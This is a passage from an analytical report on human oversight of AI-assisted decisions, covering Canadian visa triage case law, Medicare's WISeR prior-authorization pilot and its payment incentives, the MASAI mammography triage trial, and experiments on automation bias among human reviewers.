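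In *Haghshenas* (2023), an applicant who had been refused a work permit argued that the decision was really the product of artificial intelligence, in the form of Chinook. Justice Brown held that an officer had made the decision and that the court had to assess whether it was reasonable, whatever tools the officer had used. BC Injury Law's headline, *Federal Court Greenlights Use of AI to Write Legal Decisions*, overstates the ruling, since the court did not find that software had written the refusal. Under European law on automated decisions, by contrast, much depends on whether a person was genuinely involved.

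The Canadian approach has some merit because applicants can challenge a poorly reasoned refusal without knowing anything about the software. Such a refusal is just as bad if an officer wrote it unaided. The Supreme Court's *Vavilov* ruling requires reasons that are transparent, intelligible and responsive to the evidence. The immigration practitioner Cassandra Fultz told New Canadian Media that she routinely sees refusals that fail this standard, with a stock sentence about the purpose of travel and no discussion of the documents.

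The approach works less well when an officer gives adequate reasons but reached them after the sorting had made refusal seem likely. An applicant needs evidence to argue this, and the court has made that evidence difficult to obtain. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* says that *Mehrara* (2024) entitles applicants to know "not much at all" about the use of such tools. Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made with AI* concludes from another case that speculation about an officer's tools will not make a decision unfair, and suggests that *Pjetracaj* (2025) may point towards a requirement of "clear evidence".

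Yameena Ansari, another immigration lawyer, says that the records applicants can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated triage played a part, and that applicants have no formal way to challenge their classification. IRCC could add such a note and disclose the tier once it has decided the application. The department might object that people would collect enough tiers to work out the secret rules, which is a reasonable worry with hundreds of thousands of applications a year. It could instead disclose the tier only to the court, so that a judge could compare refusals across tiers without anyone learning how to get into the fast tier.

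## Medicare's AI-assisted prior authorization

Canada's visa software may approve applicants but not refuse them. A pilot in Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people over 65, has nearly the same rule. Software may approve a doctor's request for a treatment, but a clinician must review every denial. The big difference is that private companies run the software, supply the clinicians and earn a share of what Medicare saves when they deny a request.

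Prior authorization requires a doctor to get the payer's confirmation that it will cover a treatment before the treatment is given. It is routine in private insurance and in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that people can choose instead of Original Medicare, which the government runs itself. Original Medicare has mostly reviewed claims after treatment, if at all. In 2023, prior authorization applied to less than 1% of its spending on Part B, which covers doctors' services and outpatient care, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*.

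The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and should run until the end of 2031. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, hired one company for each state: Cohere Health, Genzeon, Humata Health, Innovaccer, Virtix Health and Zyter. The pilot applies to treatments including steroid injections into the spine for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, a type of keyhole surgery for arthritic knees, and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. CMS looked for non-emergency treatments with published coverage rules, and picked some partly because software could approve them with little manual work.

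### From request to appeal

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) describes how a request is handled. A doctor's staff send the patient's records to the company through its online portal, or to the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims, which forwards them. If the company's software finds that the records meet Medicare's criteria, it can approve the request without anyone reading it. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that Humata's chief executive calls this an "immediate yes".

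Any other request goes to a clinician with relevant expertise, who can approve or deny it. The company has three days to answer, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient.

After a denial, the doctor can add documents and resubmit the request as often as they like. They can also ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company, which CMS calls peer-to-peer review. Neither step is a formal appeal, because Medicare's appeals process covers only denied claims. Before anyone can appeal, the doctor has to warn the patient that Medicare will probably not pay, treat them anyway and submit the claim. The regional contractor then denies it, and the doctor or patient can appeal. Few patients will want to do this for a procedure like back surgery, because they might have to pay for it themselves.

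A doctor can also skip prior authorization, treat the patient and send in the claim. The company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays, and this review can take weeks or months. CMS plans to exempt doctors who get at least 90% of their requests approved. This "gold card" is a kind of graded review based on the doctor's record instead of the contents of the file.

### How a denial earns money

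To calculate a company's pay, CMS multiplies the number of denied requests that never led to a paid claim by the average regional claim for that treatment over the previous 12 months. It then reduces the result by the percentage of such claims that Medicare used to deny, and pays the company a share of what remains. That share can be as much as 20%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group quoted by Courthouse News.

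If the average claim is $5,000 and Medicare used to deny 3% of claims, each denial that stands saves $4,850. A company with a 20% share of the savings earns $970 for that denial and nothing for an approval.

CMS has several protections against excessive denials. It pays the company only once for the same patient, doctor and treatment within 120 days, however many times the doctor resubmits the request. If the doctor resubmits, CMS can hold the payment for up to a year to see whether the denial stands. It takes the money back after a successful appeal. The company also bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission, which gives it a reason to get the first decision right.

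These protections work only if someone contests the denial. The company earns nothing for a wrongly denied request if the doctor resubmits it and wins, but if the doctor gives up, the company earns $970, the same as for a correct denial.

The quality score is supposed to catch those cases. It is based on audits of the company's decisions, how quickly it makes them, and surveys of doctors and patients. But CMS records obtained by EFF show that a low score reduces payment by only 5% to 10%. In the example, a company with 2,000 lasting denials earns $1.94 million, and a 10% cut costs it $194,000. The company could earn that back with about 220 more lasting denials. CMS can also withhold payment altogether or end the contract, which is a much stronger threat if the company believes CMS would do it.

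The formula would also reduce a company's income if it explained the criteria so clearly that doctors stopped sending weak requests. Medicare would save money, but the company gets paid for denials and would have fewer requests to deny.

This matters for the clinician's sign-off because the clinician works for the company that profits from the denial. The company can encourage denials without asking for them, because it decides how many cases clinicians get in an hour, what the software shows them first and whether they keep their jobs. The regional contractors that normally review Medicare claims don't profit from denials, since CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews.

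### How long clinicians spend on a denial

CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that any recommendation to deny will come from a licensed clinician, "not a machine". The clinician will still know that the software did not approve the request, much as a Canadian visa officer can work out that a file was not routine. CMS's rule specifies who must review a denial but not how long they should spend on it.

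In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims in which the test did not match the diagnosis, and the doctors rejected them in batches. Cigna replied that the software was simple code-matching, not AI, and that nobody lost care because the patients had already had their tests. But a doctor had signed every denial, so a signature doesn't prove that anyone read the file. Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026) write in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* that reports of AI-assisted blanket denials have since increased, particularly in Medicare Advantage.

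Nobody has published a comparable figure for WISeR, but the number of denials allows an estimate of the staff needed for proper review. Two of the companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the pilot's first three months. At ten minutes each, those denials would have kept about seven clinicians busy full time. At Cigna's pace, one clinician could have signed them all in a day. CMS could check the companies' staffing records to see which pace is closer to theirs.

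There is no proper override rate either. The nearest figures come from a *Washington Post* analysis of Texas, cited in EFF's lawsuit and relayed by AASM, the professional society for sleep medicine. The analysis found that 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after human review. If software made all the early approvals, clinicians approved 22 of the remaining 38 requests per hundred, or 58%. That would be good evidence against rubber-stamping, at least in Texas. However, the software may have passed on the requests it couldn't decide, in which case the clinicians were not overriding anything. The final denial rate of 16% was also twice the 8% in Medicare Advantage, though WISeR covers treatments that CMS chose because it suspected waste.

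CMS requires companies to report data such as denials, resubmissions and how often they reverse their own decisions. Its published list of required data does not include how often clinicians disagree with the software. In June 2026, Democrats in Congress asked the agency for more data, including the number of decisions overturned and its audit findings (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

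### The records released in September and October

Much of what the public knows about the pilot comes from a lawsuit EFF filed in March 2026 to obtain CMS's records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) summarised the roughly 1,000 pages that EFF published in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 further pages in October.

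The October release includes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reported on the letters and the companies' replies.

| Company | State | CMS's complaint | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
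| Zyter | Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems that "did not affect the clinical review process" |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | Its portal was still not working after a month's extension | None in the release |
| Virtix | Washington | Some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and its "denial patterns" raised questions | None in the release |

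Most of these are logistical failures. A company can have a broken portal and unsent letters even if its clinicians decide every case correctly. Zyter makes this argument in its reply, and it is plausible, since the company joined about a month after the others and said it was meeting its deadlines by the end of February. Only the remark about Virtix's denial patterns concerns clinical judgment, and there CMS had only asked whether the company followed its guidance. CMS later required a corrective action plan from Virtix because it had missed 72-hour deadlines, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

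But missing or blank letters can also hide bad judgment. A doctor who never receives a letter may not know that the request was denied, and one who receives a blank letter won't know which document to add. Resubmission, the easiest way to correct a wrong denial, depends on those letters, and if the doctor gives up, the denial counts as a saving.

EFF found in the September records that Virtix denied more requests than it approved in the first three months. The denial rate in Texas was 16%. Virtix's clinicians might have been too strict, but doctors new to the system may also have sent incomplete records, and some of the denials may later have become approvals. Someone would have to reread the files to find out. The records also show that one request to a WISeR company went unanswered for 83 days. EFF had also asked for any tests of the software's accuracy, but its list of the released documents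 mentions none.

Some of the early errors probably favoured patients. About a month before launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. If it did so, some treatments in Ohio got no real review, and no patient would report that failure.

Ohio doctors still complained of delays. In March, one practice described waiting more than six weeks for the tracking number that goes on a claim. Another respondent had watched three patients cry at the bedside while they waited to hear about surgery for spinal fractures. According to KFF Health News, Medicare's advisers have flagged that operation, kyphoplasty, as overused. An operation that surgeons perform too often may still be right for a particular patient, and the clinician is there to make that judgment.

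The best figures on waiting times come from an April survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association. The hospitals reported that procedures they once completed in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. The survey is small and covers only Washington, the state where Virtix works. Hospitals also lose money when Medicare denies a claim, and the senator who published the results opposes the pilot. But CMS's own complaints about missed deadlines make the hospitals' account fairly credible.

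### Why fewer procedures don't prove correct denials

Neprash and Barnett's October 2026 paper in *JAMA* was the first published study of the pilot's effect on treatment. They used Epic Cosmos, a large database of electronic health records, to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country from January 2024 to June 2026. Spinal steroid injections fell 15% below the level predicted by trends elsewhere, and the other targeted services fell by nearly 20%, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). Both gaps were largest in the first three months, then narrowed.

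Levin-Scherz (2026) gives the raw changes behind these estimates in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. The last column below compares the two groups of states directly, so it differs slightly from the study's own results.

| Services | Change in pilot states | Change in other states | Pilot states relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal steroid injections | −7% | +14% | −18% |
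| Other services in the pilot | −22% | −4% | −19% |
| Services planned for the pilot but never included | −2% | +5% | −7% |

The services in the last row are a useful check because anything besides the pilot that reduced treatment in those states should have reduced them too. Their change was not statistically significant, and Levin-Scherz reasonably concludes that prior authorization drove the larger falls. But if the 7% gap is real and unrelated to the pilot, it accounts for over a third of the effect.

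The database also includes patients who are not on Medicare, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it was. If half the injections went to people outside the pilot and their treatment didn't change, a 15% fall overall would mean a 30% fall among people in it.

The pilot very likely reduced treatment, but the study can't show whether the clinicians denied the right requests. Suppose doctors in one area would normally have given 1,000 injections and gave 850. Some of the 150 patients who went without may not have needed an injection, and others may have needed one and been wrongly refused. Some doctors may never have sent a request because of the paperwork, and some patients may still have been waiting in June. The 15% drop doesn't separate these cases. Neprash says the key question the study can't yet answer is whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

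The narrowing gap also has more than one possible explanation. Barnett suggests that doctors may be adapting quickly to the new system. This could mean that they have learned which records to send, and that prior authorization now changes little except their workload. But a backlog would produce the same pattern, because a patient who began an eight-week wait in February would be missing from the first quarter and appear in the second.

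### The agency's case

CMS bases its case on the cost of unnecessary care. It cites estimates that waste makes up about 25% of US health spending and that Original Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Critics of the companies' incentives sometimes leave out that doctors also have a financial interest in doing more procedures, because Medicare pays them for each one.

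Unnecessary treatment can also injure people, since even an operation that does a patient no good exposes them to pain, bleeding and infection. CMS cites a 2019 study estimating that treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths. Abe Sutton, a senior CMS official, acknowledges that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud or abuse. The agency sees that as a reason to keep the list of treatments short and to exempt doctors with good records.

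The agency can also point to its own experience with prior authorization. After it introduced the requirement for a group of outpatient procedures that includes eyelid surgery and vein treatments, half-yearly spending on them fell by nearly a third, from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. An evaluation of prior authorization for routine ambulance journeys found no increase in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths. That evaluation is the strongest part of the case because it measured patients' outcomes as well as spending.

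CMS admits that the evidence for the technology is at an early stage. It cites a pilot in which Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts processed 88% of requests for hip and knee procedures in real time, and a study in which a machine-learning model closely matched physicians' recommendations on back surgery. Patients whose requests clearly meet the criteria benefit from an immediate answer, and doctors benefit from knowing before treatment that Medicare will pay.

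CMS stresses that coverage hasn't changed. The companies apply existing rules, only earlier, and patients keep their right to appeal. The agency excluded emergency care and treatments that would be risky to delay. It promises to watch for later harm, such as more emergency visits or painkiller prescriptions among people who didn't get an injection. Its letters show that it noticed the companies' failures within weeks and demanded that they fix them.

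This is a good case for requiring prior authorization for overused treatments, but a much weaker one for paying reviewers from the savings. In Original Medicare, CMS usually reimburses prior authorization contractors for their costs, so past results are weak evidence of how reviewers behave when a denial earns them money. The promise to avoid urgent care may not last. An internal planning document from June 2025 listed cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the services CMS might add later.

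### Who makes the decision, and whether the pilot will continue

In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office ruled that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies (*Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, 2026). Medicare's regional contractors still formally approve or deny these claims, but they must follow the company's determination. The company's clinician is therefore the last person who can prevent a wrong denial before treatment.

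GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it took effect, because a new decision-maker that is paid differently could change which claims succeed. The health department had argued that its notice was only guidance and that the pilot was voluntary. GAO replied that the pilot was voluntary for the companies but largely not for the doctors. GAO did not find that the companies had wrongly denied anything, and it acknowledged that requiring clinicians to make the final decision was meant to reduce errors.

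The ruling did not stop the pilot, but it gave opponents in Congress a way to try. In July, the Senate voted 46 to 50, along party lines, against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). But a month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR and anything similar in Original Medicare.

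That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. The law was still in force in early December 2026 but expires on 11 December, which gives WISeR's opponents a chance to cut off the pilot's funding in the next spending bill. They will probably have a better chance after Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

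## A randomised trial of triage in breast-cancer screening

Medicare's pilot reduced treatment, but that doesn't show whether reviewers stopped the right treatments. Reviewers' mistakes are easier to count in breast-cancer screening, because an overlooked cancer often causes symptoms within a couple of years. Swedish researchers used this in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI triage. Clearing a mammogram, a breast X-ray, is much like approving an application, and recalling a woman for more tests is like asking an applicant for more information.

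### How the trial sorted the images

In the ordinary Swedish procedure, two radiologists read every woman's images, and the second can see the first's opinion. In the AI group, software called Transpara first gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. The 2023 safety analysis *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reported results for the first 39,996 women in that group.

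| Risk score | Radiologists | Marks on suspicious areas | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The software could not score the other 306 women's images, which went through the ordinary procedure. Radiologists saw the risk score from the start but looked at the images once before seeing any marks. For the 1% of images with the highest risk, they were told to recall the woman unless the software was obviously wrong.

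Lång and colleagues let radiologists see the scores "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, and a high score to make them less likely to dismiss a real cancer. Canada's immigration department tries to prevent this kind of influence by hiding its sorting rules from officers.

Radiologists could also easily become complacent when reading the low-risk images. At 50 examinations an hour, the rate that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist reading only images with scores of 1 to 7 would find about one cancer every 100 hours.

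The trial had several protections against this. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read images alone, and 14 of the 16 had more than five. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so nobody could choose the easier work. The researchers could also have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. After 80,000 women had enrolled, the rate was 6.1 in the AI group and 5.1 in the ordinary group.

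### More cancers found with fewer readings

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gave the detection results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers that screening had not found. The counts given below for those cancers come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

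| | AI triage | Ordinary screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, an average of 1.15 per woman instead of 2.07, yet found 29% more cancers per woman screened. They recalled slightly more women, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the rate of false alarms was almost the same in both groups. The researchers did not measure how much time this saved.

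Some of the extra cancers may have been overdiagnosed. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never cause harm, compared with 45 in the other group. But about half of the increase was in high-grade cases and none was in the lowest grade, which makes overdiagnosis less of a worry.

### What interval cancers show about misses

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some interval cancers are ones that the radiologists overlooked, so the interval cancer rate is a check on clear results. Few permit offices have a similar check on their approvals. Lång told Live Science, in *'A second set of eyes'*, that the rate is also a good stand-in for deaths from breast cancer, which the trial did not measure.

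Not every interval cancer is a screening mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw possible signs of cancer in only 37 (31%). Many of the other cancers had probably grown since the screening. Counting interval cancers also leaves out overlooked cancers that grow slowly enough to be caught at the next screening. Random assignment should give both groups a similar number of fast-growing cancers, so the comparison is still fair.

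MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by no more than a margin set in advance. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, taking into account the work that triage would save. The AI group's interval-cancer rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The top of that range was below 20%, so the method narrowly passed.

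The 12% reduction in interval cancers could easily be chance, because it amounts to only 11 fewer cases. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, calls it nonsignificant, though news reports often present it as proven. The trial gives good evidence that triage did not cause a large increase in interval cancers, but much weaker evidence that it prevented any.

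The 20% limit on the increase in interval cancers could also allow a much larger percentage increase in oversights. If the Swiss proportion applied in Sweden, radiologists would have overlooked visible signs in about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the ordinary group. A 20% increase would add about 19 interval cancers, and if all of them were oversights, oversights would rise by about two-thirds. The lower rate in the AI group makes such a large increase unlikely, but a permit office that used the same limit might be accepting a much larger rise in oversights than 20%.

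Gommers and colleagues found a clearer difference in sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening caught. It was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant gain. However, the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer found between screenings, so most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and screening is meant to find those early, but others might never have caused harm. Results from later screenings should help to distinguish the two kinds.

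### Every image still had a human reader

At least one radiologist read every examination in the trial, so it did not test letting AI clear low-risk images alone. The trial saved work by dropping most of the second readings. Blackstone (2026), in the newsletter article *AI Reads First*, summarises the result as "44% fewer exams", but the women had just as many examinations. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI, because the method still needs at least one radiologist.

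Images with scores of 1 to 7 made up three-quarters of the total, but radiologists found only six of the AI group's first 244 cancers among them. Leaving those images unread would have saved another 30,000 readings, but those six cancers would have been missed, along with any others the software had scored too low.

In a trial in Córdoba, Spain, Elías-Cabot and colleagues let software label low-risk examinations normal while two radiologists read the rest with AI support, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8%, too much to meet the trial's own standard, according to the summary on cancer.fr.

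These results are promising for automatic clearance, but a detection rate counts only the cancers that screening found. The main danger of leaving images unread is that the software clears an image from a woman who has cancer and nobody notices. Measuring that risk requires following the women for interval cancers, as MASAI did.

### Experiments in which AI made radiologists worse

Other experiments on mammography have found serious harm. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram was shown with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

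Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 45.5%. That group had only five people, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The experiment also didn't include unaided reading for comparison, so part of the gap may come from the help that right suggestions gave.

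A newer study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), did include unaided reading. Ten readers from England's screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases six weeks later with AI marks. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed. The median reader found 71% of these (about ten) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it.

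This is complacency more than automation bias, because the problem was what the software left unmarked. When the software raised false alarms, the same readers correctly cleared 39% of those cases, compared with 21% when they read them without the software. The researchers therefore want developers to focus on reducing missed cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Lowering the threshold for a mark would do that but would also produce more marks, and readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on cases with none.

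Eye-tracking suggests why the same software can both help and harm. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Searching this way is efficient if the software has marked the cancer but works poorly if the cancer is somewhere else.

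People don't always defer to software, however. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a 2026 study, found that when the first reader was wrong, the odds of the second reader reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the first reader was AI rather than a person. But final decisions were less accurate overall with AI as the first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

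### How both results can be true

MASAI measured the net effect of triage on all the women screened, while the experiments measured what happens when the software is wrong. Suppose marks help radiologists find 10 percentage points more of the cancers the software detects (an invented figure), and radiologists find 32 points fewer of the cancers it leaves unmarked, as in the study by Taib and colleagues. If the software marks 85 of every 100 cancers, radiologists find 8.5 more of the marked cancers and 4.8 fewer of the unmarked ones, a net gain of nearly four. If it marks only 65, the share in that study's test set, they find 6.5 more of the marked cancers and 11.2 fewer of the unmarked ones, a net loss of nearly five.

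A good overall result can therefore hide real harm to the people whose cancers the software misses. As in the invented permit office, the balance depends largely on coverage. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same version of Transpara gave its top score to 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers. The 45% figure is a better guide to what the software can add, because radiologists had already found the other cancers without it.

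The Swedish procedure probably also reduced the harm. Radiologists looked at the images before they saw the marks, and two of them read each of the images most likely to show cancer. They also knew they were in a trial, which may have made them more careful than they would be in routine screening.

That care may not last. Lång and colleagues warn that proof of the method's safety could lead radiologists to rely on it too much. The unchanged rate of false alarms shows only that radiologists weren't following too many wrong marks, though Lång and colleagues took it as a sign that the AI had not introduced a harmful bias. The later results on interval cancers are better evidence about omissions, but they cover women screened over only 20 months, when the system was new to the programme.

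### What carries over to permits and licences

Swedish screening started with two readers for every image and could drop one. Many permit offices have only one specialist per subject, so dropping one would leave nobody to read some parts of a file. The Spanish trial is a closer comparison for those offices, and for Canada's automatic approvals of visitors' eligibility. MASAI is a good comparison for offices that already have a second reviewer and are considering using that person only on the riskier files.

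Screening also has one well-defined target, so a single score can express how likely an image is to show cancer. A building plan can be routine for zoning but structurally dangerous, so an office would need a separate score for each subject, much like the NRC's separate bins.

Later outcomes are harder to get for permits than for cancer screening. Sweden's cancer registry helps researchers find cancers diagnosed after screening, but no registry lists the weak beams in approved houses, and a weak beam may hold until an earthquake forty years later. Visa overstays are the nearest equivalent to registry data in the cases so far, and most offices would have to rely on quality samples instead.

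The radiologists in MASAI were also unusually well practised. Twelve of the 16 read at least 5,000 cases a year, all of the same kind and with the same question in mind. A reactor specialist may see a handful of power uprates in a year, each at a different plant. The specialist can learn more from each file but has far fewer chances to learn how the software goes wrong.

Transpara is an image classifier, trained and tested on more than 200,000 examinations, including over 10,000 cancers confirmed by biopsy. It gives each examination a score, so researchers could count the cancers at each level and check whether the sorting worked. An office using a language model would have to sort comments such as "no significant concerns" into fixed categories before it could test them in the same way. Unlike tumours, applicants can also adapt to what a model overlooks.

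Even a classifier needs local testing. In a 2026 study of Google's mammography system, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran the software at 12 sites in the British health service without letting it affect patients' care. They had to reset its threshold because the new cases differed from the earlier ones. MASAI used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and one reading centre. A much larger trial in England, with nearly 700,000 women over the next three years, should broaden the evidence, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

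A permit office would be safer running its own trial than assuming that MASAI's result applies to its files. It could randomly assign half its files to triage and half to ordinary review, then have specialists reread a sample from each group without knowing which group a file came from. MASAI needed 100,000 women because interval cancers are rare, so an office where missed defects are more common could use fewer files. Before starting, the office would have to write down how many extra missed defects it would accept in return for the hours saved.

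## Experiments on reviewers who are shown AI suggestions

Permit reviewers mostly check figures, text and drawings, not mammograms. The experiments closest to their work are smaller and more artificial than MASAI, but the experimenters know exactly what the software got wrong. They can therefore observe how people respond to a bad suggestion and, in a few studies, to a problem the software didn't mark.

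### When correcting an error takes extra work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 US crowdworkers to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had in fact written these AI suggestions. Each person saw ten tables, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the statement correct or incorrect. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

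Some participants who rejected a figure had to type in the right one, while others only had to reject it. Those who had to type accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people more likely to accept figures without making them less accurate overall.

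In an approvals office, approving a file may take one click, while refusing it requires written reasons. If the result carries over, that difference in effort produces more wrongful approvals and fewer wrongful refusals. Beck and colleagues suggest splitting the work so that the person who judges a figure never has to replace it.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about AI and automation. Those with favourable views were less accurate and accepted more wrong figures than sceptics, though sceptics tended to reject more correct ones. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about sceptics may explain the result. Even so, an office that tests a new tool on enthusiastic volunteers may be choosing the people least likely to notice its errors.

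Offering a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. Half the participants could win £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate tenth. The bonus may have been too small or too unlikely to matter. Whether the AI's first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong also made no difference.

People caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those they had to apply the reporting rules to recognise as wrong. The study had no group working without suggestions, so we can't tell whether the AI helped. But the reviewers' score of 68% looks poor, since anyone who rejected every figure would have scored 57%.

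### Wrong scores labelled human or AI

Crowdworkers have no training in emissions accounting, but teachers mark work as part of their job. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested 1,339 working teachers in Greece on marking. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested score of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grader. The suggested score was always wrong. It was either too harsh, for work that deserved 8, or too lenient, for work that deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the correct one.

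| Suggested score of 5 | Correct mark | Average gap, labelled human | Average gap, labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

The AI label made the gap 22% larger when the score was too harsh, according to a regression that adjusts for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties. The raw averages differ by 0.2 points, or about 14%. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. That estimate is imprecise, but a combined analysis confirmed that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

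The gaps between the teachers' scores and the right score are more worrying than the effect of the label. A list beside the exercise marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so the right score was easy to work out. The teachers' scores were still 1.4 to 1.9 points away from it on average. No group marked the work without a suggested score, so some of that gap may reflect the teachers' own marking habits.

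Teachers who rated the grader as more competent changed its harsh scores less. This may explain much of the label's effect, although the teachers gave these ratings after marking. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they fit Beck and colleagues' finding that people who like AI catch fewer of its errors.

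A harsh score resembles a recommendation to refuse an application. The experiment therefore somewhat supports approve-only automation, since reviewers may be more likely to let a wrongful refusal stand if software proposed it. But the teachers were further from the correct mark when the suggestion was too lenient, regardless of who had supposedly made it. They may dislike giving anyone 2 out of 10, and permit officers may be similarly reluctant to refuse applications.

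Labels can also change what people look for. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of code review, 37.5% of participants changed their criteria when they believed a language model had written the code. Those who trusted AI expected fewer logic errors and more quality problems. A reviewer with these expectations might spend their time on untidy code and overlook a wrong calculation.

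### Problems the model did not flag

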